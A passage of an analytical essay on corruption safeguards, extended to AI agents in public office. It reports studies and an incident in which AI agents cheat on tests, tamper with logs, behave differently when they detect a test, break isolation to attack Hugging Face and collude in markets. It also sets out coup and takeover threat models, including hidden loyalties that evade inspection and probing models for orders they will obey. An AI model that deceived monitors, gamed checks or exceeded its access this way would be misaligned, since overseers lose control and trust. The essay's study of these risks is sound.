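People have also had to override a blockchain's rules. In 2016 a thief exploited a programming mistake to take ether worth roughly 50 million dollars from an investment fund on Ethereum. Most users then switched to new software that returned the investors' money. The refund depended on thousands of people agreeing that this was theft, even though the program had allowed it.

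### The disputed minerals deal

Blockchains have even more trouble with facts about the outside world. Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, and it holds the bets on a blockchain. Byrnes says its system works well until someone has to decide who won.

In March 2025, bettors on the site Polymarket had staked about 7 million dollars on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Polymarket sends disputed questions to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on the answer and lose part of their deposits if they vote with the minority. No deal had been signed, but the voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to one. Traders who examined the public voting records found that one holder had cast about 5 million votes, roughly a quarter of the total, from three accounts.

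Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its guidance to bettors, but it refused to refund them. The two countries signed a deal on April 30, a month after the deadline. Critics accused the large holder of voting to win his own bets. The voting records can't prove that, and other voters may have voted with him because they expected his side to win and didn't want to lose their deposits.

UMA's designers intended that buying enough votes to falsify an answer would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But that has to be true for every large bet, and someone who already holds many votes doesn't need to buy them. In August 2025 UMA began allowing only approved users to propose answers to Polymarket's questions. That probably reduced the number of bad proposals, but someone has to choose the approved users.

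A police force would face the same difficulty many times a day. A blockchain can prove that an officer signed a charge against a driver, but not that the driver ran the red light.

### What armies, police and tax services lack

Maghribi merchants and pirates expected to deal with the same people again, so a cheat had future income to lose. A merchant could eventually learn what his pepper had sold for, and pirates could watch the quartermaster divide the plunder. A merchant could also hire another agent, and a crew could vote for another captain. A cheat could seldom steal enough to make up for what he lost, because an agent held one cargo at a time and a pirate captain had no way to overpower his crew.

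Blockchains have some of the same advantages, and their users can even leave with a copy of the record. When a businessman gained control of the Steem blockchain in 2020, helped by votes from cryptocurrency exchanges, many users copied it to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out his company's holdings.

The table shows how far the three state services meet these conditions.

| Condition | Tax service | Police | Army |
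|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Yes, with most taxpayers | Often not, as with drivers stopped on the road | Yes among soldiers, but a coup may need to succeed only once |
| Acts that others can check | Yes for wages and bank interest, rarely for cash | Seldom, without a witness or recording | Seldom, because plans are secret |
| Exit for the public | No | No | No |
| Little to seize | Partly, if no official controls much revenue | Partly, because officers can extort people for years | No, because soldiers can take the government |

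The tax service comes closest, since it can check most income against reports from employers and banks. But the freedom to switch agents, which protects merchants from a dishonest one, would make some tax fraud worse. Competition between officials helps against extortion, but not when the public shares in the gains from bribery. If citizens could choose among several passport clerks, a clerk who demanded a bribe would lose applicants to the others. If they could choose their tax inspector, many would choose one who took a small bribe and cancelled the bill.

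Police officers and drivers often meet only once, and a driver can't hire a different officer. Body cameras make some encounters easier to check if the officer can't switch off the camera and someone independent keeps the recordings. A force made up entirely of selfish officers might still keep good order among its own members, as the pirates did, while robbing drivers.

Armies are furthest from these conditions. By the guards calculation, a small group of soldiers who can seize a government may gain more by doing so than from any salary. On a pirate ship, the people who needed protection from the captain were armed too. Switzerland is closer to this than most countries, because its army is made up mainly of part-time citizen soldiers, many of whom keep their rifles at home. A Swiss general who wanted to seize power would need some of these citizens to join him and others to stay at home.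 But the citizens who opposed him would still have to agree on when to resist.

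## AI agents in positions of authority

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction. Unlike the merchants, pirates and blockchain owners who enforced rules on one another, they may have nothing of their own to lose. Governments have so far given AI mostly narrow administrative jobs. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) lists examples in procurement and compliance, as well as Albania's 2025 appointment of an AI system as a minister to tackle corruption.

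Corruption requires a private gain, and it isn't obvious what an AI agent could gain. It has no debts to pay or children to support. But developers train agents by rewarding certain results, and an agent that breaks rules to get a better score behaves much like an official who breaks them for money. An agent can also serve someone else's gain, as when a contractor talks it into approving his bid. Self-interest in an AI agent can only mean that it keeps a rule when breaking it would set back whatever goals the agent has.

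### Which safeguards carry over

A wage premium may have no effect on an AI agent. If the state catches an AI tax inspector favouring a company and replaces it with another copy that has the same goals, the company will still get its favours, so the threat of dismissal does not deter the inspector. There is also no obvious equivalent of prison for an AI agent.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. One of his examples is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, whether it must report back and whether it may delegate to other agents. A human employee could get equally vague instructions, but would risk his career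 by guessing wrong.

Reputation is also a weaker safeguard with AI agents. A Maghribi agent who stole a cargo couldn't return under a new identity. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that people can copy AI agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, so a bad record may not attach to anyone. He therefore proposes holding responsible the people or organisations that run the agents, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used. These operators do have money to lose, so a state could require them to post the kind of deposit that Becker and Stigler proposed for officials.

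Safeguards that don't depend on an agent's motives carry over better to AI agents. A bank's report of a taxpayer's interest income contradicts a false assessment, whether a person or a program made the assessment. An agent without the power to cancel tax debts can't be persuaded to cancel one. The state can also log everything an AI agent does, which no police force can do with its officers, but the log is useful only if the agent can't alter it.

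The biggest advantage of AI agents is that a ministry can test one on thousands of invented cases before giving it any power, then test the same agent on the same cases under different rules. Törnberg proposes experiments of this kind, with matched groups of agents in different institutions.

If an AI agent would take a bribe in 1% of cases, 300 independent test cases have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. Undercover investigators could not realistically test one traffic officer that many times. But the tests work less well if the agent can tell them from real work, and *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when they detect a test. If an agent recognises 95% of the test cases and behaves well in those, the same 300 cases have only a 14% chance of exposing it. Restoring the 95% chance would take about 6,000 cases,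 which is feasible with software, but no number would be enough if the agent recognised every test.

### Copies that fail together

Requiring two officials to agree helps most when they fail independently, and two copies of one AI model probably don't. They have the same training and blind spots, so a forged invoice or a clever argument that fools one is likely to fool the other.

Suppose that each of two checkers fails with probability c, and that the correlation between their failures is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is

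P = c² + ρc(1 − c)

The first term is the chance if the checkers are independent. The second is their covariance, which is their correlation times c(1 − c), the variance for each checker.

| Chance that one checker fails | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |

If two checkers' failures have a correlation of 1, the second checker adds no protection. Correlation multiplies the chance that both fail by more when the checkers are reliable. A correlation of 0.5 triples that chance for checkers that fail 20% of the time, but multiplies it by about 50 for checkers that fail 1% of the time. A ministry that tests its AI auditors carefully and then uses the same model for all of them could greatly overestimate its protection.

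Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'. This should lower the correlation, though probably not to zero, since companies train their models on much of the same text. One benefit of identical copies is that when a tester finds a flaw in one, the developer knows that all the others have it and can correct them together.

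### A simulated government

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru tested how AI agents behave when they hold public office. In each run of their simulation, between 21 and 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank, a parliament and a court. Each agent had its own goals and powers and could send messages to the others. A program called the game master passed on the messages, decided what followed from each action and updated the state of the country. It did not introduce corruption, and it stopped agents from declaring what another agent had done.

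The study compared three forms of government. The one it called communist concentrated power in an executive that planned the economy. The socialist one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The US federal one had separate branches, independent regulators and an audit office.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru divided the transcripts into 42,263 segments. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each segment from 0 to 5 on abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm, and combined the scores into a weighted average. A segment counted if the average was at least 3 and the judge's stated confidence was at least 70 out of 100. For example, scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 give an average of 3.1, just above the minimum.

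A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment fell into any of 14 categories of misconduct. It counted as core corruption if a segment fell into one of eight narrower categories, such as bribery, extortion or embezzlement, and as severe core corruption if that segment also scored at least 3.5. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each definition, in that order.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
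|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 42 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

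The figure after each Qwen model's name is its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), a rough measure of the model's size.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt in every run. Their figures only partly support this. For GPT-5 mini and Claude alone, average core corruption differs by 36 percentage points between the best and worst governments and by 26 between the two models. But across all the models except the 4-billion-parameter model, the governments' averages range from 48% to 69%, while the models' averages range from 23% to 93%. Choosing a better model seems to help at least as much as choosing a better form of government.

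Most of the percentages come from only ten runs, so they are also very imprecise. For example, Claude's rate of core corruption under the federal government was 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

Using an AI judge raises a further problem. At least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments. The majority agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, but the judge missed 26% of the segments the majority considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are, if anything, slightly too low. That would be reasonable for a count of segments, but a single flagged segment marks a whole run as corrupt. The table covers 180 runs, each with about 235 segments if they were evenly spread. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.3% of segments would then find corruption in half of all honest runs.

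The three governments are stylised and differ in many ways at once, including the number of agents, so the comparison can't show which feature of the socialist one helped. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the political labels in some runs with GPT-5 mini and saw a similar pattern of misconduct. They also mention light safeguards that reduce the risk in some settings, but they list all their comparisons of specific safeguards, such as a written ban on bribes or a block on private messages, as not yet run.

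The paper explains the results for the Qwen models by capability, suggesting that a capable enough model overwhelms any form of government, but this fits the results poorly. The 4-billion-parameter model was severely corrupt in every run, while the 9-billion-parameter one was severely corrupt in only half of its runs under the socialist government. Claude is far more capable than these small models and had the lowest corruption rates overall. Differences in safety training are a more plausible explanation, or perhaps small models write confused stories that the judge mistakes for plots.

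The simulation shows that agents can produce what looks like bribery and fraud without being asked to. But no people played the same game for comparison, and the agents were writing a story in which nothing real was at stake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke rules on real computers while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents found ways to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

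OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices investigating AI agents' behavior. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. According to Greenblatt (2026), a post with the same title, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

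According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents assumed that a scorer would read their reasoning records and mark them down for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. No such scorer existed, and the cheat would have earned full marks.

Fear of detection therefore led the agents to attack what they took to be the means of detection rather than stop cheating. In the wage formula, the state sets the probability of detection. This is a reasonable assumption for a traffic officer, but an agent that can break into computers may be able to lower that probability.

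Some agents also ended their own runs to get information for the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports an exchange in which one agent argued that another's sacrifice could "save hundreds". Shutdown is a weak punishment for an agent that is willing to end its own run for the group.

Many agents recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. Officers in a police force that has passed its tipping point reason the same way. Another agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access the group had stolen.

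A few agents refused altogether. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Social Europe mentions a minority who called the attack unethical. In at least 20 transcripts, the agent considers whether it should take part in the attack or other cheating, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case. Three agents considered warning a human, but the investigators found none that did.

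Some of the 500 agents outside the group of 700 were working on other ways to cheat, and many may never have had to decide about Hugging Face, so the split doesn't show how many of the 1,200 were corrupt and how many were honest. The agents also came from very few models, so their decisions were far from independent. As evidence about AI in general, they are more like one person's behaviour on 1,200 occasions than the behaviour of 1,200 people. It's also unclear how easily an agent in an isolated test could have reached a person who would read its warning.

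Other evidence suggests that the case was extreme but not unique. In May 2026, METR had already published accounts of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigation itself depended on correlated checkers. The three researchers didn't have time to read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. Wijk found the model "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went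 rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This is an example of a high ρ, which can arise without a plot when a checker finds the same arguments convincing as the agents it checks.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of an episode that lasted about two months. In this it resembled the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors, although these investigators published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI admitted that it should have responded sooner to early signs of trouble, and promised stronger isolation and more computing power for monitoring its agents' reasoning (ITPro, *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*).

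### Fines for colluding firms

Pierucci and colleagues think that developers can't rely on training alone to make agents behave, so they propose governing groups of agents from outside. In their scheme, Institutional AI, a public document lists the states an agent can be in, such as clear, under review or penalised. It also lists the evidence that moves an agent from one state to another, the penalties, and how the agent can recover its standing. A program applies these rules and keeps a permanent log.

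*Institutional AI*, a companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tests one application in simulated markets where two AI-run firms repeatedly choose how much of several goods to produce. If the firms specialise in different goods, they face less competition and can charge higher prices. Earlier research had found that AI agents often divide markets this way without being told to.

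The researchers compared 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion, and 90 in which a program monitored the market and imposed fines. The fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profits for repeated offences. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% with only the ban, and 5.6% with monitoring and fines. When both firms used GPT-5 mini, they colluded more with the ban than without it.

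This is good evidence that penalties can influence AI agents where a written rule does not. It also qualifies Kolt's doubts about incentives. The researchers had told the agents to maximise profit, so they knew how much a fine would set back that goal. If an agent's real goal is unknown, nobody can tell how big the fine should be.

The program that monitored the market used fixed formulas, so the firms could not persuade or bribe it. Every firm's output was also public, whereas a tax service has no such view of cash payments. The program checked for market concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. If the firms had colluded in a different way, they could have escaped the fines, and the researchers' measurements could have missed the collusion.

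Using models from different companies didn't reduce collusion. Without rules, pairs of different models colluded slightly more on average than pairs of the same model, though the difference may be due to chance. Mixing models can make checkers' errors less alike, but it doesn't give the checkers opposing interests.

### Separated powers on a blockchain

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a more ambitious system for agents that belong to different owners. The agents write the rules as programs on a blockchain, ordinary software carries them out, and a panel of humans settles disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who puts down a deposit and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. This follows Törnberg's advice to hold operators responsible.

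The panel's members put down deposits too. Suppose a project is worth 700,000 and has seven judges, who each deposit 100,000. Five of them must agree to a serious decision, so Ruan and Zhang reckon that corrupting the panel would cost at least 500,000, or 71% of the project's value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational. This holds if the briber can take only half of the project's value, but if he can take all of it, he still makes 200,000. The calculation also assumes that a corrupt judge is certain to lose his deposit. If the chance of losing it is only 50%, a bribe of a little over 50,000 is enough for each judge, and bribing five judges costs about 250,000.

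AgentCity also depends on some honesty. Ruan and Zhang assume that most owners are reasonable and that the agents who register members, run debates and turn decisions into code are trustworthy. They leave dishonesty among these agents for later work. A dishonest agent who writes the code could undo much of what the voters decided, just as the tax technician can change a taxpayer's recorded wages.

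AgentCity is so far a design. Ruan and Zhang have registered a plan to test it with 200 agents (60% cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile), but they had not yet chosen the main AI model. A good result would show that the system can withstand a large minority of self-interested or hostile agents, but not what happens when nearly all agents are self-interested.

### Would AI agents keep norms for their own sake?

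Both proposals matter more if AI agents have no norms of their own. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsic norm-followers. He expects the share to be 0% among future artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

Byrnes's reason is that programmers don't know how to build the innate reward for approval that he thinks people have. Suppose that a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them, which would give it no reason to behave when it is alone.

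Byrnes is much less sure about language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They learn largely by imitating human writing, so they also pick up some of the behaviour that comes from wanting approval. Optimists expect this behaviour to last as the models improve, while pessimists expect it to break down. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't think language models will lead to AGI. His 0% forecast is therefore about systems that learn mainly by trial and error. He allows that programmers might find a way to add a reward for approval to such systems, though he isn't confident that it would work.

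One commenter objected that developers already build sophisticated AI systems that don't pursue their goals ruthlessly, and that engineers have a good record of making complex systems predictable. Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human. Its only goal is to win, and he says nobody knows how to reach that level of play without building a system like that. In his view, imitating people can't take an AI far beyond what they already know, so developers who want more will have to use methods that make it ruthless.

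The OpenAI agents give some support to each side. They came from language models that had also learned by trial and error, and according to Social Europe this training had rewarded earlier hacking and coordination. When OpenAI removed the agents' first communication channels, later agents rebuilt them. The agents also tried to hide their cheating from an imaginary scorer, as Byrnes would expect of a robot that only wants to look obedient. But a few agents refused to join the attack, although no one had offered them anything for refusing. They may have been following a norm or expecting the scorer to penalise the attack. As with the South Korean officers who stalled, their conduct alone doesn't show which.

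The evidence on enforcement gives less reason for optimism, because even the agents that thought the attack was wrong let the others continue.

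## When AI replaces officials who could refuse an order

An AI tax inspector that only followed its superiors' orders would take no bribes from shopkeepers, but it would also audit the president's rivals if told to. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders, delay them or tell a journalist. In South Korea in 2024, parliament overturned the president's declaration of martial law partly because enough soldiers and officials refused or delayed their orders. If AI systems do these people's jobs, a ruler needs far fewer people to go along with him.

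### Fewer people to persuade

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers who could stop cooperating. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

A leader with robot soldiers doesn't have to share the gains of a coup with human accomplices or convince hesitant officers that he is going to win.

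A ruler can use AI to abuse the tax service without any robots. Suppose a president wants to audit 10,000 people who gave money to the opposition. If the work takes 300 auditors and each has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If three technicians can do the same work with software, the chance falls to 3%. Governments also have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a ruler use those powers against all his critics.

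Taxpayers could lose influence too. Forethought compares AI with oil and other natural resources, which can make a government less accountable because it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers might also be free to ignore the workers. If AI had replaced them, they couldn't pressure the government by striking.

Most tax work happens at a desk, so AI could probably replace tax officials sooner than police officers or soldiers. But a ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other troops from intervening.

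### How a coup could get past existing safeguards

Forethought is mainly concerned with future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Such systems could be openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the president insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey his illegal orders. Every earlier step could look lawful, so a court might have no clear reason to intervene until the robots were already on the streets.

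Inspections might not reveal a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the army buys for its robots. The army's inspectors would test the robots and find nothing wrong, because the robots would behave well until he gave the signal. If the inspectors used the same company's AI to help them, that AI would also be loyal to him.

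Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. It expected methods for both detecting and hiding loyalties to improve, but feared that the leading company would know more about both than any outside auditor.

A third danger is that a few people could have much more powerful AI than everyone else. They could hack the army's machines, which would be easier if most ran similar software. They could also have automated factories build weapons in secret, with no workers to raise the alarm. Or they could stage an ordinary coup, take over an AI adviser that most officers consult, and use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. Singh found that coup plotters seize broadcasting stations for much the same purpose.

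These scenarios have no past case to check them against. The robot-soldier scenarios need machines that no army has yet, while the false-advice scenario needs only officers who have come to rely on a single system, so it seems likely to become possible earlier.

### A state too weak to govern

AI could also weaken the state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates its people and one that can't govern them. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

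AI agents could help a taxpayer hide money behind fake identities and complicated chains of companies. Billions of agents acting for different people could also produce more transactions than human inspectors could follow. If the state can't keep up, it loses revenue and authority to private groups with better AI. A country that kept its tax service entirely human, so that officials could still refuse orders, might therefore become unable to collect its taxes. Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AI but keep people in meaningful control of it.

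Both dangers could arise in the same country. A government might be unable to tax rich people who have good AI, yet have enough AI to track and prosecute ordinary critics.

### Rules, suppliers and audits

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could command only a few machines, so a general would still need many people under him. Or large groups of machines could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

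A president could cancel such rules if they were only his own government's policy. The main US rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are in a Defense Department directive that the government could withdraw at any time, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A law would be harder to remove, and Congress could pass one in the annual bills that authorise defence and intelligence work.

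Buying from several independent suppliers is meant to limit the damage from a hidden loyalty. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. If one company supplies the whole force, there is a 5% chance that all of it is disloyal. If four companies supply a quarter each, the chance that at least half the force is disloyal falls to 1.4%, but the chance that at least a quarter is disloyal rises to 18.5%. Using several suppliers therefore makes a country safer only if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones. The suppliers must also be independent in practice, because if all four used the same AI model to design their products, whoever had corrupted that model could control the whole force.

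Legislators could check how the government uses its AI systems. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official records, that software alert courts or congressional committees to suspicious behaviour, and that Congress's own auditors get more capacity to examine military AI. But much of the government's use of AI is secret, and its contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, so they can't see what their models are doing either. Forethought also recommends sharing information with legislators from every major party, which would help because the opposition has a stronger reason to look for abuses.

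A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that they would still prevent some attempts to seize power, because many people would try only if they got an easy chance.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another approach is to build refusal into the AI agents. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose "law-following AI", which would serve its principal only within the law and refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they contrast it with "AI henchmen", which obey their principals whether or not an order is legal. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them a person's rights. The proposal combines advance approval of an agent's design with penalties afterwards, including for the people who direct it.

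An AI agent has no pension to lose, so the proposal depends mostly on how the agent is designed. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that developers can't simply program a modern AI system to obey the law the way they can program a cash machine to refuse an overdrawn customer. The system learns its behaviour in training, and nobody can reduce it to fixed rules.

The law also leaves gaps. Many offences depend on intent, which distinguishes an official who undervalues a house by mistake from one who does it for a friend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Some acts are also harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer is allowed to read one person's public posts, but there may be no law yet against a system reading everyone's and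 compiling a file on each citizen, in which case a law-following agent would do it if asked.

An AI agent that refused whenever it saw any legal risk would be of little use to a police force, because officers often have to act before anyone knows how a court will rule.

### Who decides what is unlawful, and who can retrain the system

In a constitutional crisis, a president may call an order legal while parliament calls it illegal. Forethought considers several ways for an AI system to choose between them and finds problems with each. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, those people have too much power. If it defers to a court or committee, the judges could stage a coup by declaring that they hold all government power. Human soldiers would probably ignore such a ruling, but a perfectly deferential machine would carry it out. If the system interprets the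 law itself, someone may find an unforeseen loophole. A more promising approach is for the system to predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, though this is hard to define. Forethought most firmly advises testing systems on an enormous number of unusual cases before using them.

A leader can also test AI soldiers in private, whereas a general who tried dozens of wordings of an illegal order on his colonels would soon be arrested. If a robot soldier refuses 95% of the wordings of an illegal order, a leader who tries 45 of them on a private copy has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

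He may also be able to retrain the system. Developers often keep versions of their models with few restrictions for internal use, and engineers who adjust a model for ordinary research can weaken its restrictions in the process. Forethought therefore recommends requiring several people's permission for access to unrestricted models and having different teams control different stages of development. It also suggests keeping a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can check whether someone has altered the model. But this check can't detect a loyalty the model already had when the fingerprint was made.

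A proposed rule from the agency that handles much federal purchasing could give the government broad ownership of modifications to the AI systems it buys, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*. This would reduce the government's dependence on a private company, but could also make it easier for officials to keep a version that no longer refuses orders.

### Human refusal is unreliable too

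AI agents should be compared with real officials, who do not always refuse orders they could refuse. South Korea's police mostly obeyed the order to close off parliament, and the American tax service gave addresses to immigration agents even though its acting head had resigned over the agreement to share them. A ruler who looks certain to win can also rely on self-interested officials to obey.

AI agents could also apply the law more evenly. In the United States, automated audits target people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for the software to handle. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think that more capable AI could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

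Enforcing rules uniformly could be harsh. American drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police officers usually let them. Tesla's self-driving software learned the same habit from drivers, and in 2022 the regulator made the company remove it. A government that enforced every rule this strictly on people would be oppressive, although the strictness might also force it to repeal some bad laws.

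AI agents leave better records than people do, since they can write out their reasoning and other AI systems can search it for signs of abuse. But records are useful only if someone acts on them. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently.

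An AI agent that refuses more reliably than a person could still be a weaker safeguard, because its copies all make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and fails if 100 of them refuse. If each human soldier has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, about 200 will refuse and the coup will almost certainly fail. If 1,000 identical robots have a 95% chance of refusing, they either all refuse or all obey, and the coup succeeds 5% of the time. This example overstates how safe human soldiers are, because they watch what other soldiers do and so don't decide independently. Even so, a mixed force seems safer than either, as long as the robots can't carry out the coup alone.

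### The Pentagon and its suppliers

Most of the more than 1,000 uses of AI in a 2023 inventory of the American government produced data or helped officials decide, according to Bullock and colleagues. The armed forces have since gone much further. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to develop uses of AI for national security, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). That December it announced GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. The military used Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. People still give the orders and carry out most of them, so they still have the power to refuse.

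The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that AI was too unreliable for such weapons, and that some surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company was concerned only with these two broad uses, according to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*.

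On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from Pentagon contracts. A judge in California temporarily blocked the decision and in August ruled it illegal, calling it retaliation against a critic, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. But Hegseth had also relied on a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under that law.

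The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

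The Pentagon has a serious argument that a company restricting its model decides for every soldier who uses it, though nobody elected the company, whereas a soldier who refuses an order decides only for himself. The court also did not find that Claude had refused an illegal order. But the ruling gives suppliers a reason to sell models that refuse less. Seventeen former national security officials warned that it would discourage developers from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

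Having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop one whose model refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing documents that a news site obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI says the phrase did not appear in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

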